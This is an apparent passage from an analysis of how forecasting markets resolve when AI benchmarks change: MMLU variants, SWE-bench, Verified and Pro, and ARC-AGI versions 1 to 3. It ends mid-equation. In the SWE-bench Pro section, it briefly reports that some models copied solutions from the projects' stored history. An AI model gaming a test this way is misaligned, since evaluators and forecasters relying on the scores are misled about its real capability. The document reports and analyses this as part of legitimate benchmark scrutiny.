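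The audit's scores for human sexuality deserve less trust than the rest of its comparison. After the faulty questions are removed, GPT-4's score falls from 91% to 43%, while that of a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 40% to 95%. Even if Gemini lost none of its correct answers, a rise to 95% would require removing about 58% of the questions, and the audit doesn't list human sexuality among the subjects with more than 10% errors. Faulty questions alone therefore can't explain the change. Gemini may have refused many questions in one of the two runs, or the grading code may have misread its answers.

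A forecasting question that named MMLU-Redux would still need to specify whether faulty questions count and which edition to use. Gema and colleagues labeled the faults but did not replace the answer keys with their experts' answers, so a score on all 5,700 questions still includes the errors. The public dataset is edition 2.0.

MMLU-Pro is a successor by a different group. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that it has ten options per question instead of four, more questions that require reasoning, and none of the trivial or faulty questions its makers found in MMLU. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that it has 14 categories and 12,032 test questions, so a minimum for each of 57 subjects has no direct equivalent. A 90% average could still be required, but guessing scores only about 10%, and the questions are harder. The date could therefore only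 move later, as it did between GLUE and SuperGLUE.

A threshold on MMLU-Pro would be more reliable in one respect, because scores depend less on how the prompt is phrased. When its developers tried 24 phrasings, scores shifted by 4 to 5 points on MMLU but only about 2 on MMLU-Pro. For a system near 90% on MMLU, the choice of prompt could affect its score as much as the faulty questions do.

The Metaculus condition mentions neither MMLU-Pro nor MMLU-Redux. MMLU-Pro is hard to describe as the dataset "developed by" Hendrycks and colleagues, while MMLU-Redux at least consists of their questions. Metaculus worded two of the other conditions more loosely, accepting a "sufficiently similar" Turing test in one and a "sufficiently similar" assembly task in the other.

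### The "comparable data set" in the weaker question

Metaculus has a companion question on the first "weakly general" AI system, with easier conditions. Its early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a score of 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in GLUE. It gave Winogrande, a larger set of these puzzles, as an example, and allowed a "comparable data set for which human performance is at 90+%".

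This wording protects the question from the problems MMLU had. If Winogrande had a faulty answer key, or its answers leaked into training data, a resolver could use another set without rewriting the question. The human score is also a useful check, because people who know the right answers would score badly on a test with the error rate of MMLU's virology questions.

Forecasters do not know in advance which test will count. The versions of the puzzles in GLUE and SuperGLUE both meet the requirement on human performance. In 2019 Microsoft's MT-DNN fell just short of 90% on GLUE's version, and other systems passed 90% on the original puzzles. If the original puzzles counted as "robust", the condition was met by 2019. Since the question is about the first system to succeed, accepting more tests can make the date earlier but not later.

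The early text left disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice. Forecasters therefore knew how a dispute would be decided but had little idea how the panel would rule. A fixed list of acceptable tests would have kept most of the flexibility and made the outcome easier to predict.

### The community's dates

Sometime after mid-May 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second.

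Before that, Metaculus had shown medians of 23 June 2028 and February 2033. The date for general AI moved more than two years closer. The looser MMLU condition was already in place in February, when the median was April 2033, so the edit is unlikely to explain the move. Some forecasters may also be predicting their own idea of general AI with little regard for the four conditions, in which case changing the version of MMLU would not change their dates.

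## SWE-bench and its curated subset, SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests programming ability using 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests. In August 2024, OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench released SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, on which GPT-4o scored about twice as high as on the full set. At the end of 2024, the best score was 29.38% on the full set and about 62% on Verified, so a question asking whether the best score would exceed 50% by then would resolve no on the full set and yes on Verified. Verified became the usual version, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported flaws in about a sixth of its tasks. Within months, several models scored higher than seemed possible given those flaws.

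### What a system has to do

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems with it. Each report is called an issue. SWE-bench uses issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem.

Grading relies on unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as intended. Some tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the system has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the system has broken anything else. The system can't see the tests and has to pass all of them.

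The programmers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a solution must display a warning in the exact words the programmers chose in a later discussion, but the system can't read that discussion.

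### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, about three quarters of the full set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer on either question was enough to exclude a task.

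The developers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI rejected 68.3% in total, including some with other problems. It acknowledged that this strict rule probably removed some sound tasks. About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a programmer more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random.

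GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified with the same agent software, Agentless. That is about 367 tasks in all, 166 of them in Verified, which implies that it solved about 201 of the 1,794 tasks outside Verified, or 11%.

Some of the improvement came from easier tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take over an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. But even if GPT-4o had failed every task over an hour, having fewer of them would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. The shorter tasks in Verified may also have been easier on average, but OpenAI found higher scores on Verified even among tasks with the same difficulty rating, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

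OpenAI announced that Verified "supersedes" both the full set and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that the benchmark's creators had released in March 2024 to reduce the cost of testing. Lite had already caused confusion. On 5 August 2024, eight days before Verified appeared, the best agents scored 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. Forecasters who wrote "SWE-bench" in a question that autumn could have meant any of the three sets.

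### Three questions about SWE-bench

The first of these questions, Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, was a small market in which 16 traders bet play money on whether a system would pass 50% in 2024. After Verified appeared, someone who seems to have been the market's creator asked the traders how they felt about switching to it. The market would keep using the full set if most of them opposed the change, and "to make it fairer, it should be a majority of people voting NO". That could mean a majority of everyone who replied, or of the traders who had bet on No and stood to lose from the switch. There is no sign that a vote took place, and the market resolved No on 1 January 2025.

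The question would probably have resolved Yes on Verified. The description of Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* puts the best score of December 2024 at approximately 62.2%, about 12 points above the 50% threshold. A trader commenting on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* linked to the official leaderboard and gave the same number, up from 54.2% at the start of that month. Both sources probably took the number from the same leaderboard, so the comment adds little independent confirmation. A Yes would have been in doubt only if the creator had refused to count the leading systems, which was possible because the question's title doesn't define an "AI SWE model".

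Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) opened in March, five months before Verified was released. "Unassisted" was then a leaderboard category. According to Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, it meant that systems had to find the files to edit themselves instead of being told which ones. The Metaculus question resolved at 29.38%, just below the median forecast of 30.9% from 25 forecasters.

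The resolver used the full SWE-bench, since the score of 29.38% is 674 of its 2,294 tasks. Neither Verified nor Lite could have given that result, because a single run on Verified's 500 tasks can produce only multiples of 0.2%, and one on Lite's 300 tasks only multiples of a third of a percent. If the question had moved to Verified, the answer would have been about 62%, twice the median forecast. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 29.4% to 34.8%, so a community that was almost exactly right about the full set would have appeared badly wrong.

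The third question, Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), opened on 16 August 2024, three days after OpenAI released Verified. Its title now ends with "[Edit: Verified version]". Metaculus already displayed those words in February 2025, several months before any system reached the threshold, so forecasters had time to adjust. The question resolved to 12 June 2025, seven weeks before the median forecast of its 11 participants. In September 2024, the same Metaculus community opened a companion question, Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), which named the subset from the start.

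| Question | Version used | Answer | On the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% in 2024? (Manifold) | Full set | No | Probably Yes |
| Best unassisted score before 2025 (Metaculus) | Full set | 29.38% | About 62% |
| Date of 75% (Metaculus) | Verified | 12 June 2025 | Unknown, probably much later |

The last cell is uncertain because developers had largely moved to Verified. To reach 75% on the full set, a system would have had to solve 1,047 more tasks than the 2024 record holder, and someone would have had to pay to run it on all 2,294.

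A question can therefore name its version clearly and still be hard to resolve. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* describes SWE-bench as 2,294 tasks and requires a result published by OpenAI. But OpenAI had declared the full set superseded, and it reported GPT-5's score on part of Verified. The resolver would have to accept a score on a different set of tasks, wait for a full-set score that OpenAI may never publish, or annul the market.

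### What a Verified score implies about the full set

Suppose a resolver in January 2025 had only the Verified score of 62.2%. It means 311 solved tasks out of 500. The official site, SWE-bench, lists 2,294 tasks in the full set, so 1,794 remain, and the system might solve none of them or all of them:

lowest possible full-set score = 311 / 2,294 = 13.6%

highest possible full-set score = (311 + 1,794) / 2,294 = 91.8%

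The 50% threshold lies well inside that range. A higher Verified score would not have settled the question, because solving all 500 tasks guarantees only 21.8% on the full set, and a system that solved none of them could still reach 78.2%. No Verified score can prove either answer for a full-set threshold between those two figures, such as 50% or 75%. The full-set record limits the possible Verified scores even less, because the 674 tasks solved could include all 500 Verified tasks or none of them.

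To estimate a full-set score from a Verified score, a resolver needs an assumption about the other 1,794 tasks. Passing 50% on the full set takes 1,148 solved tasks, so a system that solved 311 Verified tasks (62.2%) would need 837 of the others, or 47%. GPT-4o had solved only about 11% of them, a third of its rate on Verified. If the same ratio applied to the system with 311, it would solve about 21% of the other tasks and score 30% on the full set, close to the actual record of 29.38%. The match may be partly luck, because the ratio comes from a single model and the Verified and full-set records may belong to different systems. It is still good evidence that the Manifold market was right to resolve No on the full set.

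A random sample supports much firmer conclusions than a curated subset. Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, scored 13.86% on a random quarter of SWE-bench. A trader on Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?* called the score misleading because it did not cover the whole test. The creator of a related Manifold market, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, planned to accept the score for the 4% and 8% thresholds after waiting a few days to make sure it was legitimate.

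That was reasonable. A quarter of the tasks is about 573, which gives a standard error of about 1.25 points for the difference between the scores on the subset and the full set. The 8% threshold was almost five standard errors below Devin's score. The market also had a 16% threshold, which was less than two standard errors above Devin's score, so there was a small chance that the full set would have given a different answer for that threshold.

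### Verified scores also depend on the software

Specifying Verified in a forecasting question fixes the list of tasks but not the harness, which is the software and settings used to run a model. In SWE-bench, the harness gives the model tools to search and edit files and sometimes lets it try several solutions. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that GPT-4o scored 23% on Verified with one harness and 33.2% with another. They measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, while its developer reported 57.6%. A question about whether that model could pass 50% on Verified would have had two defensible answers.

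Epoch AI upgraded its harness for the benchmark on 12 February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade covered the agent software, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could read and write. Epoch AI then reran the most important models, and their scores rose "significantly". Its standard graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

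This differs from a rescoring because Epoch AI had the models attempt the tasks again, but the effect on a forecasting question can be the same. If the criteria name Epoch AI's chart as the source, an old model can pass the threshold on the day of an upgrade, with no change to the model or the tasks. Epoch AI made three smaller updates by 6 March and expected none of them to affect scores.

Developers have not always used the same tasks either:

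| Who ran the test | Tasks used out of 500 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 |
| Epoch AI | 484 |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 |

The omitted tasks usually failed to run on the tester's computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which could move a score by at most 3.2 points, but the actual effect is much smaller. GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard, for example, would drop from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI left out 23 tasks and used the other 477, which could in theory move a score by up to 4.6 points. One Manifold trader complained about this, but the omission would matter only for a system scoring very close to a threshold.

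The official site has two lists for Verified. One includes systems with any harness, and the other, the default view, shows results for models run in the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench team says it doesn't tune this program for higher scores and that small changes in its version number should make little difference. A resolver can't determine which list to use from a rule such as "standard SWE-Bench Verified methodology", the phrase in one of the Manifold markets.

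Metaculus and OpenAI disagree by at least two months about when the record on SWE-bench Verified reached 75%, even though the forecasting question specified that version. Metaculus counted the threshold as reached on 12 June 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that the state of the art had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which puts the record just below 75% as late as August 2025. OpenAI may have looked only at results that developers announced with their new models, while Metaculus may have accepted an agent that another company built around an existing model.

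### The audit of February 2026

That slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% made OpenAI suspect that the remaining failures came from faults in the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and published the findings on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

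They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. For pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that gave the function another name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered extra work. One human fix for sympy, a mathematics library, had dealt with three separate issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
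- The other seven tasks had various other problems.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of Verified. If no system could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would have been about 13 tasks short of it. The number of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that were difficult for o3. Tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions are more likely to be among those o3 solved, and these faults raise scores without affecting the highest possible score.

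Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Like OpenAI, they started with difficult tasks. They sampled 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. They deliberately applied a strict standard, so leniency is unlikely to explain the gap between their 35% and OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI used more reviewers per task and selected tasks differently, and some of the gap may reflect differences in how much reviewers expect a good programmer to guess.

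In early 2025 a trader on Manifold reasoned that the best score for that year would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but probably not if 7% were. The ten forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) expected 94.2% by the end of 2025, but two months later OpenAI gave the record as 80.9%.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Within five months of the audit, five Anthropic models had scored more than 83.6%. R&D World (2026) compiled four of the scores from Anthropic's documents, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June. The fifth comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. The last column of the table shows how many of the 82 faulty tasks each model must have solved even if it solved all 418 others.

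| Model | Score on Verified | Faulty tasks solved, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 62 |

OpenAI had already attributed such scores to models seeing the solutions during training. The projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting named `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

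OpenAI then tested three models for memorized material: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details from them. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given only its identification number. These results show that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. The models with the highest scores came later, so this test did not cover them.

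Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about its own model, Mythos Preview. According to an online summary titled *SWE-bench*, Anthropic examined contamination at length in its document on the model and concluded that it did not explain the improvement. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor for this check. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since OpenAI was questioning a test on which a competitor led and Anthropic was defending its own results.

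A system may also pass faulty SWE-bench tasks without having memorized the solutions. Each faulty test still accepts at least one correct solution, the human one, whereas a wrong answer key on MMLU always costs a system the point for the right answer. The system could guess the name `get_annotation` from the names of similar functions, or notice the other two sympy bugs and fix them too. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and if some are only difficult, 83.6% is not a firm limit. Solving 62 of the 82 faulty tasks by skill and good guesses would be remarkable, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

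### SWE-bench Pro as a replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI that has 731 public tasks and requires larger code changes. OpenAI found some contamination in Pro too, but it was rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates its withdrawal to 8 July 2026. By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers, five per task, counted 249.

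Some of these faults make tasks too easy. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining 180 or so broken tasks would limit scores to about 75% if no system could solve them. The same calculation with the researchers' figures gives about 77%. The best score on Pro was therefore already above its apparent ceiling as well.

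OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week. In Anthropic's comparison, that model scored 64.6% on Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the test. But others had reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, checked the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Epoch AI deletes that history when it runs Verified.

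### What this means for markets on 95%

Traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* bet on when a system will first average at least 95% on Verified. They gave 2026 a 41% chance in December 2025 and 82% by May. Anthropic's scores from June and July appear to meet the condition. Fable 5's published score of 95.0% is rounded, so its exact average could be slightly below 95%. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are clearly above 95%, so the year is 2026 whichever model counts as the first.

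The remaining doubt is which sources count under the Manifold market's rules. The rules allow a "peer-reviewed paper on arXiv", although arXiv posts papers without peer review. They also allow an official leaderboard entry, and list "another credible source" among the examples. A resolver who reads that phrase broadly can use Anthropic's documents. Otherwise, the resolver has to wait for a qualifying leaderboard entry, where a model may score lower if it is run with different software.

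The faults in Verified are not grounds for resolving No, because the rules refer to the 500 tasks as they are and make no exception for bad tests or memorized solutions. Deleting the 82 faulty tasks would not change the result for Opus 5. It solved 480 tasks on average, so in the worst case, where those include all 82 faulty ones, it solved 398 of the other 418, or 95.2%. For Mythos 5, the worst case is 94.6%, just below the threshold.

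Contamination undermines the market creator's interpretation of a 95% score. The market's description says such a score would imply that an agent can reliably read "unfamiliar codebases", but OpenAI's findings suggest that some of the benchmark's code was in the models' training data.

Under the rules of the Manifold market on the best score of 2025, scores would be adjusted or disqualified if there was evidence that contamination had substantially raised performance. The rules contain no formula for the adjustment, and a plausible adjustment could change the answer. A record of 80.9% falls in the 75–85% bracket. Subtracting 31 tasks, the number of nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, lowers it by 6.2 points to 74.7%, in the bracket below. That deduction is only an illustration, since the record may belong to another model, and OpenAI published its evidence almost two months after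 the market's deadline.

Moving the 95% market to SWE-bench Pro would have reversed its answer for the time being, since the same document reports that Opus 5 scored 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro. A resolver who followed OpenAI's February advice to switch to Pro would have kept the market open past June. By July, OpenAI no longer recommended Pro either.

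## ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its makers replaced the 2019 version with a harder one in March 2025, added a set of games without instructions in March 2026, and changed the scoring of the games three weeks later. Three markets on Manifold depended on these changes. The first, about a prize, kept its 85% threshold without naming a version, and the prize moved to the harder test. The second requires a score of 85% but also has a clause on rule changes, and these two conditions will probably lead to opposite resolutions in December 2026. The third market's creator accepted the new scoring because scores under the old rules were not public.

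### What each version asks of a solver

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge.

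ARC-AGI-2 kept this format, but its tasks combine several rules or steps. ARC-AGI-3 replaced it with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The solver has at most seven kinds of action and gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. The times in the table come from the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
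|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from examples | Infer and combine several rules | Learn a game by playing it |
| Time a person needs | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | Usually a few minutes, at most about 20 |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Number of actions compared with people |

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of tasks for each version. It tests companies' models on the semi-private set over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks. It decides the contest with the private set, on which entries run without internet access.

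### o3 on versions 1 and 2

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with six samples per task. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later put the cost per task at $26 for the first run and $4,560 for the second.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was not the system ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in its medium setting. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a forum post, cites 2.9% from ARC Prize's article and 3.0% from its leaderboard. With more computing power, the model failed to respond or ran out of time on most tasks.

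The drop from 87.5% on version 1 to 3% on version 2 doesn't show how much harder version 2 is, because the scores come from different models using different amounts of computing power. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview, which scored the 87.5%, on three quarters of version 1's public training tasks. ARC Prize predicted from early testing that the preview would score under 30% on version 2.

Two small open-source programs allow a fairer comparison. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give results for both on each version:

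| Program | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 20% to 34% | 4% |

Both scores fell by a factor of at least five. For the Tiny Recursive Model, the disputed range runs from just above 8% to 45%. People did about equally well on the two versions. Crowd workers averaged 64% on public evaluation tasks from version 1, according to the online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and ARC Prize's testers averaged 60% on version 2. A threshold set at average human performance would therefore have barely changed between versions, despite the large drop in AI scores.

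Today's models have closed the gap. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified version 2 scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. In spring 2026, a Manifold trader put the best score at about 77%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other systems may already have scored higher, because in March The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described versions 1 and 2 as effectively saturated.

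ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains some of this progress. The tests store colors as digits, and ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 used the correct digits for green and magenta even though the prompt didn't include the color code or the name of the test. ARC Prize doesn't know how much this familiarity raised the scores.

### A market that fixed the percentage but not the test

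In December 2024, traders in Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* put the probability of Yes at 49%. A Yes resolution required a score of at least 85% on the private set of "Chollet's abstraction and reasoning corpus". The market's creator expected that ARC Prize might change the prize's requirements and promised to keep the market's threshold at 85%.

But 85% is harder to reach on a harder test. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that it planned to launch version 2 alongside the 2025 contest. In the same article, it promised to keep the grand prize open until someone produced an efficient open-source solution scoring 85%, again without saying which version the score applied to. One commenter on the market hoped that ARC Prize had told contestants about a possible switch "at least in fine print", because otherwise it would be unfair to people who had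 already put a lot of work into their solutions.

ARC Prize's 2025 contest rules replaced the version 1 tasks with version 2 and offered $700,000 for 85% on the new private set. Manifold still listed the market under its old title in February 2025. "(v1, 2024 dataset)" was later added to the title, and by then the price was far lower. Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* shows the renamed market at 7%, and its *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* shows it at 9%. A market with the same deadline but no version in its title stood at 5% when the renamed one was at 7%. Traders apparently thought naming the easier test made little difference, perhaps because no contest was using it any more.

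The new title settled which test the market meant, but it joined a prize for version 2 to a score on version 1. That leaves several possible readings:

| What a Yes requires | Best relevant score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize pays the grand prize under its 2025 rules | 24.03% on version 2's private set | No |
| An open-source entry scores 85% on version 1's private set | 53.5% in the 2024 contest | Almost certainly No |
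| Any system scores 85% on a hidden set of version 1 | 87.5%, by the o3 preview on the semi-private set | Yes |

The last reading conflicts with the market's text, which specifies the private set. As one trader pointed out, it also conflicts with the prize rules, which exclude closed models like o3. The market's final resolution is unconfirmed, but only a No fits its text. Another trader had opened a separate market that allowed closed models.

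The 53.5% makes the second reading look more certain than it is. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of contest entries scored 81% on version 1's private set, four points below the threshold with a year to go. The ensemble was not a contest entry, but a team that built a similar system in 2025 might have reached 85%.

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score &gt;=50% in 2025?* avoided the problem by naming version 2 and basing the answer on the contest winner's score. It resolved No on 5 December 2025, the date ARC Prize had set for announcing the winners. One trader wondered whether the market might reopen for GPT-5.2, and another asked what commercial models had to do with it.

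### Who could still measure version 1

Only ARC Prize can run a system on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. Until November 2024, a team could get a score on them by entering the contest. The contest then switched to ARC-AGI-2, so a team with a better program for ARC-AGI-1 had no regular way to show that it had reached 85%. ARC Prize could have tested such a program anyway, but its rules didn't require it to.

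The semi-private set remained in use. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* still had a page for each of the three versions, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* covers one model's results on all three. If the market had named the semi-private set, its resolver could have looked up new scores on version 1 more than a year after the contest had moved on from it.

A semi-private score close to the 85% threshold is a poor substitute for a private one. With 100 tasks and a true score of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. The o3 preview scored 87.5%, less than one standard error above the threshold, so it could easily have scored below 85% on another 100 tasks of equal difficulty. That would have been very unlikely if it had scored 97%.

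Version 2 may run into the same problem. In an early 2026 version of its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, ARC Prize announced that 2026 would be the test's final year in an official contest on Kaggle, which hosts the competition. It also said that the bonus for reaching 85% would carry over to 2027 if unclaimed, but didn't explain which contest would award it. A forecasting question about version 2's private set with a 2028 deadline could therefore still be open after the only public way to get a score has ended.

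### A clause on rule changes and a guaranteed prize

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* has much more detailed criteria, at least in its current form. In February 2025 the description presented 85% only as the goal of the competition and had no clause for a new test. Someone had rewritten it by December 2025, so early traders placed their bets before the later rules existed.

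The new criteria start by requiring ARC Prize to announce and award any part of the "$1 million Grand Prize" before 1 January 2027. Two further provisions follow:

- The "primary rule" requires the winning submission to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, or on "an officially designated successor", during an official competition period.
- If ARC Prize publishes a new test or changes the accuracy threshold, the "operative condition" is the first binding public commitment to pay the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize, or its actual payment.

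These provisions were consistent as long as ARC Prize awarded the grand prize only for a score of 85%, which it stopped doing in 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) described that year's grand prize as "guaranteed" for the best open-source solution. Under the early 2026 rules page, the prize went to the top score, regardless of what that score was.

By June, ARC Prize had changed the rules again. The grand prize, now $275,000, goes to the best written account of a solution, judged on six equally weighted criteria. In 2025, ARC Prize judged its paper prize in a similar way, with accuracy as one of six criteria. Scoring 85%, the old threshold, no longer wins the grand prize, but the first eligible solution to do so earns a separate $150,000 bonus.

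Both triggers of the rule-change clause have occurred. ARC Prize published a new test, and it removed the accuracy threshold from the grand prize. The market's two provisions now give the following answers:

| Outcome of the 2026 contest | Under the primary rule | Under the rule-change clause |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize pays the grand prize and no team reaches 85% | No | Yes |
| The grand prize winner scores 85% | Yes | Yes |
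| One team scores 85%, but another wins the grand prize | No | Yes |
| ARC Prize withholds the grand prize | No | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because either a payment or a binding commitment satisfies the clause. The March announcement of a guaranteed prize might qualify as a binding commitment, in which case the market should have resolved Yes that month. But the contest's general rules leave all awards to ARC Prize's "sole discretion", so it's doubtful that the commitment was binding.

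If ARC Prize pays a team that scored below 85%, the text slightly favors Yes, because the clause applies specifically to changes of this kind and states which condition should then count. The strongest counterargument is that under the primary rule a winner "must" reach 85%, and a resolver could read the clause as covering only when a payment counts, which would leave the score requirement in place. The mention of $1 million is a weaker objection. The grand prize was $700,000 in 2025, so a resolver who insisted on exactly $1 million could not have resolved the question Yes even while the rules still required 85%.

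The successor wording is unlikely to help. ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series, but ARC Prize is running separate contests on versions 2 and 3 in 2026 and has not moved the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the newer test. On 3 September, during the official competition period, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two test setups. Astra was not a contest submission, and its score measures efficiency rather than accuracy. A resolver who looked only for a score above 85% on a successor might wrongly resolve Yes.

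The contest is open for submissions until 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December, four weeks before the market's deadline. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes an entry that combines the 2025 winner's program with one by Case and Danger. It scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, above the 24% that won in 2025 but more than 53 points short of 85%. The most likely outcome is the one in the table's first row, where the two provisions disagree.

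Traders seem to have barely reacted to the new rules. The chance of Yes was 55% in December 2025, 46% in February 2026 and 45% in June, although the March announcement should have sharply changed the estimate of anyone relying on the rule-change clause. One trader estimated about 12%, arguing that the best contest entry was 61 points short of 85% with eight months left, but did not mention the guaranteed prize.

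A price of 45% could also reflect uncertainty about the ruling. Suppose traders believe that there is a 95% chance of a payment and a 12% chance of a winner at 85%, and let q be the chance that the resolver follows the rule-change clause. Then

0.45 = q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × 0.12

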